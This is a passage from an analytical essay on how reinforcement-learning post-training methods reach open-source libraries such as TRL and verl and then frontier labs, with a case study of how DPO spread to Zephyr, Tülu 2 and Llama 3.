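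Whether a method gets into a library also seems to depend on which part of training it changes. Ten of 187 methods for clipping, loss averaging and correcting for outdated answers reached a library, compared with four of 554 methods for choosing which answers to train on or deciding which parts of an answer deserve credit. Some of this difference may come from how the study was done, because users can often write the second kind of method in their own code without changing the library.

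Both main gaps remain when Pan removes every paper from a company that maintains one of the libraries. Large models then appear in 6 of 19 included papers and 9 of 119 others, so companies' inclusion of their own work does not fully explain the pattern.

### Does publishing the code help?

The last row of the table shows that the share of papers with a reference implementation was the same among included papers as among those not included. If a reference implementation made inclusion much easier, we would expect a higher share among the included papers. More than half of the included papers had no link to training code in their first version, so somebody else often wrote the code or the authors supplied it later. A public implementation is therefore not necessary for inclusion, nor is it enough, since hundreds of methods with public code never reached a library.

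However, the equal percentages don't rule out an effect from publishing code. With only about 30 included papers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so publishing code could still double the odds of inclusion or halve them.

The measurement is rough too. Pan recorded whether the first version of a paper linked to training code, so code released a month later is not counted, and tidy code is counted the same as code that crashes. When a second reader checked some of the papers, code release was one of the two features on which the readers disagreed most. Such random mistakes tend to make two groups look more alike than they are.

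Differences between industry and university papers could also mask a real effect of releasing code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list reasons why companies keep software private, including legal concerns, security and a wish to slow down competitors. If companies release code less often than universities but get their methods into libraries more often, because they train larger models or are better known, then releasing code could improve every paper's chances and still be no more common among the papers whose methods were included. Checking this would take a much larger sample, divided by author type.

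Studies have found that papers with code tend to get more citations. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues studied papers from 2016 to 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023). In every year, the median citation count was at least as high for papers with public code as for those without it, and papers whose code had more GitHub stars tended to have more citations. At five large machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had on average more than twice as many citations as those without. The share of papers with code fell at all five conferences in 2025.

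In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) modeled how many citations per year machine learning papers received, using papers whose results he had earlier tried to reproduce. Papers with public code had higher citation rates, and so did papers he had reproduced. He had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, so they may not be typical of the field.

The most detailed of these studies, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), also tested whether the code ran. It examined 31 language model safety benchmarks, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) and hallucination. Two researchers tried to run each one on a server with four GPUs, allowing up to four hours for each. They got 68 percent of the benchmarks to run, but only 39 percent ran without changes. The usual problems were mismatched versions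 of other software and file paths that did not exist on the server.

Benchmarks whose code ran had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Those whose code ran without changes also had significantly more, but those whose code needed repairs did not. Chu and colleagues scored code quality with automated tools that check style and ease of maintenance, and none of these scores correlated significantly with citations. The academic standing of a benchmark's best-known author did correlate significantly with citations per day, at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

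A safety benchmark is not a training method, but the result suggests that it matters whether code works right away, and not how well it is written. It also suggests that users still look for someone to vouch for the work, and a famous name may do that. None of the citation studies can show that releasing code causes citations, since careful or well-funded authors may both write better papers and find time to release their code.

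These findings are compatible with Pan's. A researcher who needs a method to compare with her own will naturally choose one with working code and cite it, which takes her an afternoon. A library maintainer has to fit the method into a large program that thousands of people depend on, and may have to keep it working for years. The code released with the paper saves him only part of that work.

### Arguing for a method inside the library

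All seven libraries are developed mostly in the open on GitHub. Anyone can start a discussion or open an *issue*, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Anyone can also submit code as a *pull request*, which asks the project to add it. Reviewers comment on the code, and if they are satisfied, someone with the right to *merge* adds it to the main branch.

Most of the general methods that no library had included seem never to have been proposed to one. Pan downloaded all 26,960 issues, pull requests and discussions from the seven projects and searched them for each of these 1,561 methods. Pan found no trace of 1,500 and only passing mentions of another 21. Somebody had submitted code or asked for the remaining 40, and maintainers had declined or redirected 12 of those.

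A second search by method name found traces of a few more methods, lowering the share with no trace from 96 to about 95 percent. Maintainers and researchers also talk in private chat groups, so a few of the missing methods may have come up there. Even so, methods seem to be absent from the libraries mainly because nobody publicly asked for them.

However good a method is, someone has to notice it, decide that the library's users would want it, write or adapt the code, and answer the reviewers before it can get into a library. An internal champion does much the same work at a lab. But a library contributor doesn't need a job at any lab, and once the method is in the library, it is easier to try at many labs at once.

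Proposing a method is often not enough to get it into a library. Of the 28 pull requests for methods that never got in, 17 were still open when the study ended, and had been open for a median of 196 days. In 13 of those 17, nobody who had previously merged code into the project (Pan's proxy for a maintainer) had replied. Requests that came without code did little better. Maintainers declined or redirected 6 of the 20, and an automatic cleanup of inactive issues closed another 8.

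A method called CFPO, for example, had pull requests at three libraries. TRL's maintainers declined it, citing problems with tests and documentation. The pull requests at verl and OpenRLHF remained open without a reply from a maintainer.

Reviewers or other users also raised concerns in 60 of the 88 pull requests that did bring methods in, usually about the design of the code or missing tests and documentation. The contributor revised the code in 49. Maintainers merged 41 with at least one concern still open, so a contributor didn't have to satisfy everyone. The typical successful pull request took only 6.5 days from submission to merging.

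Methods sometimes needed persistent support even after they were merged. NeMo-RL's developers added GSPO, removed it the next day and restored it four days later with corrected tests. Other libraries already supported GSPO by then, and a less prominent method might not have got a second attempt so soon.

Evidence that a method works seems to have mattered less. Contributors showed training results in 26 of the 88 successful pull requests and 9 of the 28 unsuccessful ones, about 30 percent of each group. Practice varied by project, and NeMo-RL's reviewers asked for results in 8 of 13 cases. The two groups differed more in whether anyone replied. Half of the unsuccessful pull requests had no reply from anyone except the contributor, compared with 17 of the 88 successful ones. We should be careful with this comparison, because reviewers may ignore a submission that looks weak, and a maintainer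 who submits code can merge it without much discussion.

The low share with training results also means that inclusion in a library can only partly replace a colleague's judgment. Reviewers mostly checked that the code was well made and fitted the library. They did not usually test whether the method improves a model, which is what a lab most wants to know before paying for a trial.

### Who the library's champions are

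A method's inventors are its obvious advocates, and they often take the first step in getting it into a library. Of 38 recent methods in exactly one library, 13 first got there through code by one of the paper's authors, usually as an example outside the main program.

When a method spread to several libraries, someone other than its authors usually added it. Pan counted 70 additions of methods that are now in three or more libraries. Named contributors who were not among the paper's authors made 40 of these, and authors made 6. Another 18 came from accounts that Pan could not match to a name, and the last 6 involved methods from blog posts with no author list. Even if every unmatched account belonged to an author, non-authors would still have made most of the additions.

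This is the best evidence that a method can spread without its inventors, but an internal champion may still have been involved. Pan compared the contributors' names with the papers' author lists, which doesn't reveal why the contributors did the work or who paid them. An engineer who adds a rival's method to verl may already have persuaded her own team to try it. In that case, she championed the method at one lab, and others benefited from her work through the library.

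People who had merged code into the same library before opened 29 of the 88 successful pull requests, or about a third. That share varies widely between libraries.

| Library | Recent methods added | Median days from paper | Successful pull requests opened by people who had merged before | Proposals for other methods | Still open | Declined or redirected | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
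| verl | 30 | 25 | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 24 | 35 | 13 of 23 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| AReaL | 14 | 170 | 3 of 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeMo-RL | 14 | 167 | 2 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ROLL | 12 | 99 | no pull requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slime | 11 | 64 | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 34 | 4 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

*Figures from Pan. "Lapsed" means that the project closed the proposal as inactive. A few proposals ended in other ways, such as withdrawal. ROLL's developers publish their code in large batches.*

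At slime and OpenRLHF, a method usually gets in because an insider wants it. The numbers there are small, but an outsider's best chance may be to interest one of the few insiders. At verl, outsiders wrote nearly all of the successful contributions. At TRL, the library's regular developers were responsible for a little over half.

### TRL's demand test and verl's recipes

TRL and verl have added the most methods, and they deal with new ones in quite different ways.

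TRL's maintainers want to know that people will use a method before it enters the library's stable tier. Hugging Face's *Experimental*, a page of TRL's documentation, describes the process. A contributor first develops the idea in a separate copy of the code, moves it into the experimental tier when it is ready for early users, and then adds tests, a short example and a demonstration. The method moves to the stable tier once its interface has settled and the community shows clear interest. Until then, the maintainers may not fix its bugs promptly, so a method without a committed contributor can stop working.

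TRL's maintainers judge demand by the number of requests and reactions. In one discussion, they also considered whether other libraries had the proposed method. Pan found that they declined or redirected 10 of the 18 proposals for methods that no library ended up including, usually because of low demand and the work of maintaining the code. Most of these proposals therefore got an answer, and a contributor who hears that nobody has asked for a method knows that it needs demand from users.

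Demand of this kind is a weak signal, though, because few users ask for methods. In the public discussions that Pan read, the most requested method was DAPO's dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward. It drew eight requests across seven libraries in 21 months, and all of those libraries except TRL now offer it. With totals this low, a few enthusiastic people could make a method look popular, and a useful method that nobody has heard of will get no requests. A demand test therefore favors methods that already have some publicity or somebody willing to campaign for them.

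The developers of verl put less weight on demand. They accept many methods as *recipes*, self-contained examples that run on the library but stay outside its main code. A recipe adds little to the maintainers' work, so they have less reason to refuse one. Pan found no public refusals among the 20 proposals for methods that stayed out, but 12 were still open and 7 had lapsed. Contributors are less likely to be refused at verl than at TRL, but they are more likely to get no decision.

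Under a third arrangement, the maintainers of slime reserve the main project for changes that automatic tests or routine training runs can check, and direct other methods to separate repositories with instructions for reproducing the results. This policy is clear and takes little effort, but it serves users less well than full inclusion, because a method in its own repository is harder to find and its authors have to keep it compatible with slime by themselves.

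Under all three arrangements, contributors still have work to do after they write a reference implementation. They may have to show demand, attract a reviewer, or maintain a separate project.

### Methods that start inside companies

Of the 31 included papers from 2025, 90 percent had at least one industry author, and only about three had none. Many of the papers with industry authors may be collaborations with universities, so the figure doesn't mean that companies invented 90 percent of the methods. But methods developed entirely outside industry were rare in these libraries.

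The pattern is clearer among the widely used methods. Pan lists 13 recent methods that are in three or more libraries, and at least seven come from companies that train their own large models. GSPO came from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, and masked importance sampling came from the report on Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model. CISPO, one of the slowest of the 13 to reach the libraries, came from the company MiniMax.

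Four more of the 13 are components of DAPO, which ByteDance developed with its own library, verl. According to verl's package page, DAPO's training ran entirely on verl, and ByteDance released the reproduction code as a recipe. One component, clip-higher, reached a library the day after the paper appeared, and all seven libraries now have it.

Companies get their methods into libraries they don't control as well as into their own. Eleven of the 37 included papers came from a company that maintains one of the seven libraries, and six of those had their methods included in that company's own library. For each of the 18 papers whose methods were added by a named outsider, at least one of those additions was to a library that the paper's own company does not run. verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime all had GSPO within a week of its arrival in TRL.

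A lab that uses one of these methods is still using an outside method. But by the time the method reached the library, someone at the company that developed it had usually secured the computing, kept working through early failures and tested it on a large model. Because of the library, the next lab didn't have to repeat that work. Libraries therefore look like a good route from one well-funded lab to another. The same figures are much less encouraging for a method from a university or non-profit with no industry partner.

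## Do frontier labs train with these libraries?

Adding a method to a library helps some labs more than others, depending on the code they train with. Some labs train with a library they publish themselves, so a method on its main branch is already in their code. Others have described an in-house stack and copy outside methods into it. The most secretive labs publish almost nothing about their training code, so outsiders can't tell what they copy.

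### What 13 model reports disclose

The best evidence comes from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they often publish technical reports on how they trained them. Pan read the reinforcement learning sections of 13 such reports, all on models with at least 100 billion parameters, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Ling and Ring 2.6 in June 2026. The table shows which training system each developer named and which widely included methods (those in three or more of the seven libraries) it reported using.

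| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training system | Widely included methods used | Other links to these methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | in-house | none | |
| Llama-Nemotron | 253 | NeMo-Aligner | none | |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 | not stated | dynamic sampling, token-level loss, overlong filtering | source of CISPO; tried clip-higher and dropped it |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | in-house | none | |
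| gpt-oss | 117 | in-house | none | |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | slime | dynamic sampling, token-level loss | |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 560 | in-house | clip-higher, Dr. GRPO, token-level loss | variants of dynamic sampling and overlong filtering |
| Ring-1T | 1,000 | AReaL | none | source of masked importance sampling; tried the truncated form |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | in-house | none | variant of rollout routing replay |
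| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 560 | in-house | GSPO | |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 | in-house | CISPO | |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | NeMo-RL | masked importance sampling | |
| Ling and Ring 2.6 | 1,000 | AReaL | none | variant of masked importance sampling |

*Compiled from Pan.*

Four of the 13 reports name one of the seven libraries, and none names TRL. Seven reports describe in-house systems. NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron with NeMo-Aligner, the predecessor of NeMo-RL.

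Even the four are not clear cases of a lab choosing somebody else's library, because in at least two of them the people who train the model overlap with the people who build the library. NVIDIA maintains NeMo-RL and makes the Nemotron models. Two of the three developers credited by name for slime, Chengxing Xie and Xin Lv, also co-wrote the GLM-4.5 report.

The developers reported using 8 of the 13 widely included methods. Token-level loss aggregation was the most common, with three reports. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so long answers count in proportion to their length. Dr. GRPO also corrects a length bias in GRPO, and overlong filtering deals with answers that the length limit cuts short. The program that generates answers and the one that trains the model on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Masked importance sampling leaves out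 tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much.

In five of the reports, the lab used at least one of these methods that another organization had developed. Meituan, which makes the LongCat models, used clip-higher, Dr. GRPO, token-level loss aggregation and GSPO in its in-house system, DORA. A lab can therefore use outside methods in its released models without training on a public library.

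Three labs reported variants of the libraries' methods under their own descriptions or names. Meituan filters out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, but unlike DAPO it samples prompts with replacement. DeepSeek's Keep Routing, like rollout routing replay, makes the trainer send each token through the same parts of the network that processed it during generation. The team behind Ling and Ring 2.6 replaced the limits in masked importance sampling with a yes-or-no test and called the result KPop. Searching these reports for the method names used in the libraries would miss these variants.

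No lab reported using SAPO, GDPO or REINFORCE++, although five libraries include REINFORCE++. Four reports mention none of the methods that many libraries include. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron came out before most of these methods existed, Kimi K2 keeps the training objective of an earlier Kimi model, and OpenAI does not describe the training objective for gpt-oss.

It is unclear whether the labs got these methods from the libraries. When Meituan reported using clip-higher in September 2025, the DAPO paper and library code for the method had both been public for about six months, and an engineer could have worked from either. The libraries added GSPO and masked importance sampling within weeks of the papers, so it is hard to separate the influence of the code from that of the paper. Maintainers may also add methods because large labs report using them. Pan read only the latest version of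 each report, so even the order of events is uncertain. A lab may also have independently found the same solution to the same training failure.

The 13 reports are not a random sample of frontier labs. They come from developers willing to publish, and Pan included only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, which excluded Qwen3 and at least five other large models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are absent, and OpenAI appears only through gpt-oss.

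### Why TRL's downloads don't measure frontier use

Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other tools in March 2026. TRL had 3.0 million monthly downloads from Python's public package index, verl had 101,600 and OpenRLHF had 3,600. The comparison left out slime, AReaL and NeMo-RL, the three of Pan's seven libraries that appear in the model reports.

Download counts measure installations, so they don't show whether anyone trained a model or how large it was. A company that reinstalls its software every time it tests a code change can add many downloads a day, and installing Unsloth or Axolotl usually installs TRL too. A large lab that keeps one copy on an internal server might run thousands of jobs from a single download. Downloads also don't track how actively people develop a library. Eleven months after its last release, torchtune had 370,900 monthly downloads, more than three times as many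 as verl.

Large labs have reasons to use something other than TRL. Hugging Face's comparison notes that TRL can train across several machines but has no built-in *tensor parallelism*, which splits the large matrix multiplications inside a model's layers between GPUs. It lists verl as supporting tensor parallelism and as tested on a 671-billion-parameter model. *LlamaRL* (2025), Meta's account of its own reinforcement learning framework, shows the need for tensor parallelism in very large models. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with PPO takes at least 512 high-end GPUs, with tensor parallelism across groups of 32 and the remaining work divided 16 ways.

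TRL's usual GRPO trainer also generates a batch of answers, scores them and updates the model one stage at a time, so the slowest stage limits the speed and some processors sit idle. Hugging Face had an early version that generates and trains at the same time, and wanted to make it more robust. It also planned better support for mixture-of-experts models, the design of 12 of the 13 models in the table. *LoongSage* (2026), which introduces a competing framework, likewise associates TRL with ease of use in the Hugging Face ecosystem and NeMo-Aligner with training at scale.

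Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta compared the speed of TRL and verl in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). They used each library to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU, about 2.5 times TRL's 1,854. On a set of school math problems, verl processed 1,500, about twice TRL's 730. These results cover one fairly small model, and both libraries have changed since December 2025. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025), written by developers of a rival system, also found that Open-R1, a public recipe that trains with TRL, was consistently slower than verl and had trouble keeping all its GPUs busy.

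The library's speed changes the earlier calculation of when a trial is worth running. In that example, building a method from the paper took 30 days of an engineer's time, while using library code took 1. Suppose the lab's own stack runs 2.5 times as fast as the library. A trial that needs 4 days of computing on the lab's stack needs 10 on the library, so the total is 34 days if the lab rewrites the method and 11 if it uses the library. If the trial needs 40 days on the lab's stack, it needs 100 on the library, and the totals are 70 and 101. With these invented numbers, rewriting takes less time overall once the trial needs more than about 19 days of computing on the lab's stack.

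TRL's simplicity is an advantage for small-scale work. It can run on one GPU with standard software, whereas Hugging Face rates verl as very demanding to set up. A lab could sensibly try a method in TRL without ever using TRL to train a released model.

### Labs that train on a library they publish

An outsider's code can get closest to adoption at a lab whose own training system is an open-source library. Once the maintainers merge the code, it is part of the software the lab uses, and most of the integration work is done. The contributor and other users can also help maintain it.

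Prime Intellect is a clear example outside the 13 reports. The company trained a 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 GPUs with prime-rl, an open library it built for the purpose (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The researchers judged that public reinforcement learning software had "notable shortcomings" compared with frontier labs' private systems, partly because existing libraries were complex and hard to extend.

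They also relied on outside work, such as Muon, an *optimizer*, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. Muon needs the complete gradient for each weight matrix, but prime-rl splits gradients across GPUs. The team's first way of gathering the pieces congested the network when training used many machines, so they switched to a different approach and used the public implementation from another project, Dion, for their main training runs. The public code helped, but somebody still had to diagnose the congestion and be willing to try again.

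Other ready-made components worked less well. PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, had an experimental feature for dividing long texts between GPUs. The feature allowed texts of up to 256,000 tokens but reduced accuracy, so the team left it out of the production run. Instead, they used code based on torchtune to move some data into the computers' main memory, and reached 72,000 tokens. vLLM's usual way of spreading generation over many machines stopped getting faster as the team added more machines, so they wrote a replacement. A small trial might not reveal these problems.

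Easy access to the code of NVIDIA's NeMo-RL was not enough to keep a published correction in use after a disappointing first result. According to Pan, one of the library's developers added the correction in June 2025. It applied to the *KL penalty*, the term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its reference model. The developer withdrew it after experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the corrected calculation standard in every NeMo-RL run that uses the penalty.

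At labs that train with these libraries, an outsider can do much of the work of spotting a useful method and fitting it to the code by submitting a pull request. Someone inside still has to vouch for the method, get it into an expensive training run and decide whether to keep trying after a poor first result. The lab's staff will probably also do some of the maintenance, because their next model depends on it.

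### Labs that copy methods into an in-house stack

Engineers at a lab with private training code can copy the loss function from the public version of a method, but they also have to connect it to the lab's systems for generating answers, scoring them and moving data between machines.

Meta tried to reduce this work when it designed LlamaRL, which it used in post-training Llama 3 models. Methods differ in how many models they run at once, and some need several reward models. *LlamaRL* describes a modular design that can accommodate these differences, so researchers can add new algorithms without rebuilding the whole system. Modular design can therefore make it easier to add methods to an in-house stack, much as it can with a public library, but only the lab's own staff can add them.

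Meta had a strong reason to build its own system, LlamaRL. In one published test of OpenRLHF, sending a 70-billion-parameter model's updated weights from the trainer to the answer generator took 111 seconds. Meta estimated that this would take more than 900 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model, whereas LlamaRL could transfer the weights of a model around that size in about 2 seconds. If the whole system had to stop for each transfer, 1,000 updates would mean about 250 hours of waiting at the slower speed and roughly half an hour at the faster one. Public libraries have since improved, but the comparison shows why a lab may copy one method from a library and reject the rest of its code.

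The surrounding system can also change how a copied method behaves. LlamaRL generates answers while training continues, so the answers come from a version of the model at least one step out of date. Meta developed its own correction to keep training stable. A method that worked well in an experiment with answers from the current model might need a similar adjustment, and a team that copied only the published loss could wrongly conclude that the method was bad.

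*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project involving Huawei that kept a public algorithm, GRPO, and changed the system that runs it. The researchers used Huawei's Ascend processors and an extended version of the MindSpeed-RL framework, and cut the time per training step by up to 62.5 percent compared with verl. A team later used their scheduler to train a telecommunications model, and the reported training time fell from more than three months to two.

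Large companies can also use different code for different models. Liu and colleagues tried TRL and verl at Meta for classifiers that detect policy violations, not for the company's general-purpose Llama models. They trained with GRPO, dropped the KL penalty partly because earlier papers recommended doing so, and borrowed GSPO's idea of normalizing over whole answers. So a public library can help bring outside methods into a company's everyday work even if the company doesn't use it to train its largest models.

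When a lab copies outside methods into its private codebase, publicity and public code can help it notice a method, and the code gives its engineers a head start on adapting the method to their systems. The lab has to do everything else itself, including maintenance, because improvements to the public version don't automatically reach its private copy.

### What closed labs disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic reveal a little about their training organizations in job advertisements. These are meant to attract applicants, so they describe responsibilities in general terms and may leave out a good deal, but they are first-hand statements about who does the work.

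OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a team that runs the final reinforcement learning for the models in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The team's first responsibility is to guide proposed additions, which OpenAI calls "integrations", into the final run and decide "what can make it in". According to another version, the team works with others across the company and relies on experiments and evaluations that are "representative of the final pipeline".

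A gain on a 7-billion-parameter model in TRL might persuade an OpenAI researcher to investigate a method, but it would not be representative of training a frontier model on OpenAI's own systems. Someone would have to build a version for those systems and make the case again with new results. An older OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Post Training Infrastructure*, describes improvements as coming "from the rest of the company", so an outside method would presumably need an employee or team to present it as their own proposal.

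OpenAI also builds training software for its own research. OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems* says the team's work "often goes beyond standard training recipes", so the team has to build the infrastructure that makes new approaches practical. OpenAI could still use public code in some parts of the stack or in early experiments.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labor in a job advertisement. Its reinforcement learning researchers build their own infrastructure and work with an applied production training team to get research into deployed models. In another advertisement, Anthropic asks engineers to debug across both research and production stacks. If these are separate programs, a method may have to be adapted twice, once for the experiment and again for the released model. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (RL Velocity)* advertisement,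 one team owns the core platform the company uses for reinforcement learning.

Neither company appears to have published an account of how it tests outside methods or which public training libraries it uses, if any. We don't know how many methods from public code their researchers have tried, how many they adopted, or how often adoption depended on an employee's advocacy. The way the work is organized suggests that people still do most of what a champion does.

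*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that its author calls speculative in places, relays a *Financial Times* report about new limits on publication at Google DeepMind. These included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several staff members before publishing. This is some evidence of secrecy at the company, but it does not concern training code.

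Secrecy makes it harder for a method's inventors to help after a failed trial. When a trial fails in an open library, the user may file a public report, and the inventor can point out a mistake such as a wrong clipping limit. The inventor may never learn about a failed trial inside a closed lab, so someone there has to suspect the settings and try again, or at least ask the inventor for advice.

### What public code can still give a closed lab

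Public code can specify a method more exactly than the paper does. An engineer at a closed lab can run the public version and her own version on the same small model and batch of answers, then compare the losses and gradients. If they differ by more than rounding error, one version probably contains a mistake or makes a different choice. For GSPO, she can consult code in all seven libraries. Pan maintains a public index that lists methods by the training failure they address and links to the relevant lines of code in each library. This should help engineers notice methods that fit a problem they already have.

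A researcher with one GPU can also try a method in TRL before asking anyone to change the lab's main stack. This can rule out methods that don't work even under favorable conditions, and a good result gives her something to show colleagues. A small test is less informative about most of the widely included methods, because they fix failures in large runs, which may not occur at small scale.

New staff may already know the method. A student who joins a lab after using GSPO in verl, or DPO in TRL, knows the usual settings and what a healthy run looks like, even if the lab uses neither library. TRL's 3 million downloads may be more relevant here than to frontier training, as a sign that many people are learning its methods. There seems to be no public data on how often new employees introduce methods they learned this way. If it is common, public libraries help outside methods partly because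 some of the people who learn the methods by using them later become internal champions.

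## Did library code cause DPO and GRPO to spread?

DPO and GRPO are the best-known post-training methods to go from a paper to widespread use. If library code caused their spread, the code should have come before the adoptions, and the adopting labs should have used it or learned from it. Similar methods should also have spread about as widely if they had library code, and less widely if they didn't. The evidence fits this explanation better for DPO than for GRPO, but in both cases people caused much of the spread that it attributes to code.

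### DPO from paper to Llama 3

Six researchers at Stanford published DPO on 29 May 2023. At the time, the standard way to train a model on people's preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually meant training a reward model and then running PPO. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open code, and that most open models described as "aligned" had received only supervised fine-tuning.

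These groups already had library code for PPO. Pan dates the first PPO implementation in any of the seven libraries to December 2022, five months before the DPO paper, and TRL had a PPO trainer as well. A few teams succeeded with PPO, including the makers of StableVicuna, which came out in April 2023. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) calls StableVicuna the first open RLHF model and "ahead of its time". So a public trainer was not enough to make PPO common among small teams. DPO was far simpler, which probably mattered more than whether code existed.

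| Date | Event | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google researchers publish SLiC-HF, a similar method | Google's own |
| May 2023 | Stanford researchers publish DPO | Reference implementation |
| August 2023 | Hugging Face releases TRL 0.5.0 with a DPO trainer | TRL |
| October 2023 | Hugging Face releases Zephyr β, with 7 billion parameters | TRL |
| November 2023 | The Allen Institute for AI releases Tülu 2, with up to 70 billion parameters | The institute's own version |
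| December 2023 | Mistral AI releases Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Not stated |
| April 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 | Not stated |

*All the models in the table used DPO.*

TRL's trainer came out two months after the paper and before any of the well-known models, which is the order we would expect if library code helped. But the first of those models came out almost five months after the paper, and the reasons for the delay show what still had to be done once the code was available.

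### Why DPO took five months to work

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) claims that DPO matched or beat existing RLHF algorithms "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". But by Lambert's account, it took other people until about the fall of 2023 to find suitable data and settings.

Kashif Rasul of Hugging Face wrote TRL's DPO trainer. The release notes, TRL's *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, list four follow-up changes to it in the same release, including one to keep all the data on the same device and another to fix the logging. A later release, Hugging Face's *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, made more substantial fixes. NEFTune dates from October 2023, so Hugging Face was still fixing important bugs in the trainer around the time of Zephyr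 or later. Some early failures with DPO may have come from the trainer's code.

The learning rate was another problem. Lambert credits the Zephyr team at Hugging Face with discovering the "weird low learning rates that are now standard", at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The appendix to the DPO paper had already given a default of 1 × 10⁻⁶, only twice as high. But TRL's trainer initially took its default from Hugging Face's general training software, where it was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the Zephyr value. TRL made DPO easy to use, but an engineer who kept that default could easily have had a bad run, while one who copied the paper's number would have been close to the Zephyr value.

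The third obstacle was data, which a trainer could not supply. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset that became public only in October 2023. Its creators collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from various models and had GPT-4 score them. The Zephyr team used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They started from Mistral 7B, which was also new, released in late September. So the team released Zephyr within weeks of getting a better dataset and a better small model.

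Preliminary results that Lambert presented in May 2024 show how much the data mattered. Hamish Ivison and colleagues began with a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Running DPO on an older set of human preferences from Anthropic improved it slightly in chat, safety and truthfulness, and running DPO on UltraFeedback improved it more. Using PPO instead of DPO on UltraFeedback improved it further, on a wider range of measures. DPO was therefore spreading while there was evidence that PPO could produce a better model, which suggests that people valued DPO because it was simpler and needed less compute. Lambert also considers the choice among DPO's many variants far less important than the starting model and the data.

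### The people behind the library code

Rasul was one of Zephyr's authors, as were Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching and Younes Belkada, whose accounts also appear in the notes for TRL 0.5.0. Some of the people who got DPO to work had therefore also written and maintained the library. Hugging Face paid for the computing and for months of their time, and the team released a model that anyone could test. This looks much like the work of an internal champion, except that they did it in public and at a company unconnected to most of the later adopters.

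Lambert also co-wrote the Zephyr paper. He then moved to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and co-wrote the Tülu 2 paper. He describes Tülu 2 as the first model to use DPO at 70 billion parameters and as strong confirmation of the Zephyr results. He knows this history well, but he took part in it and has some reason to see Zephyr as the turning point. His move also meant that the institute had someone with first-hand experience of DPO when it adopted the method.

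The institute trained Tülu 2 on Google's TPU processors, using a version of DPO written for its own codebase. This was realistic because DPO's loss is so short. In the earlier model of when a trial is worth running, suppose that adding DPO to existing training code takes 3 days instead of the 30 assumed for a typical method. With computing equivalent to another 4 days, the trial is worth running if the team thinks it has at least a 3.5 percent chance of success. TRL's code would lower that threshold to 2.5 percent, so the library made little difference to the decision for a team that already had its own training code. Zephyr probably made a bigger difference by raising the team's estimate of the chance of success.

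TRL helped people without such a codebase much more. Lambert thinks the most important effect of DPO and its relatives was to make it easier to start experimenting with post-training. Some of the people who started this way presumably went on to work at labs.

### What Mistral and Meta did with it

Mistral AI trained Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on pairs of answers. It released the model less than two months after Hugging Face used DPO to train Zephyr from Mistral's own 7-billion-parameter model. Mistral's staff probably noticed Zephyr, but they could already have been testing DPO since the summer. The company published too little about the training to show whether Zephyr influenced its choice of DPO.

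When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it listed both PPO and DPO among its post-training methods. By July, when it published its full report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, DPO was its main method for learning from preferences. Meta explained that it preferred DPO to PPO because DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions like a word limit.

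Both reasons are properties of the method that a champion could have cited, and neither depends on TRL. DPO saved a lot of computing at this scale, as the *LlamaRL* figures for PPO suggest. But Meta had to run its own trials to compare PPO and DPO on benchmarks, so somebody had to get both working well enough for a fair test.

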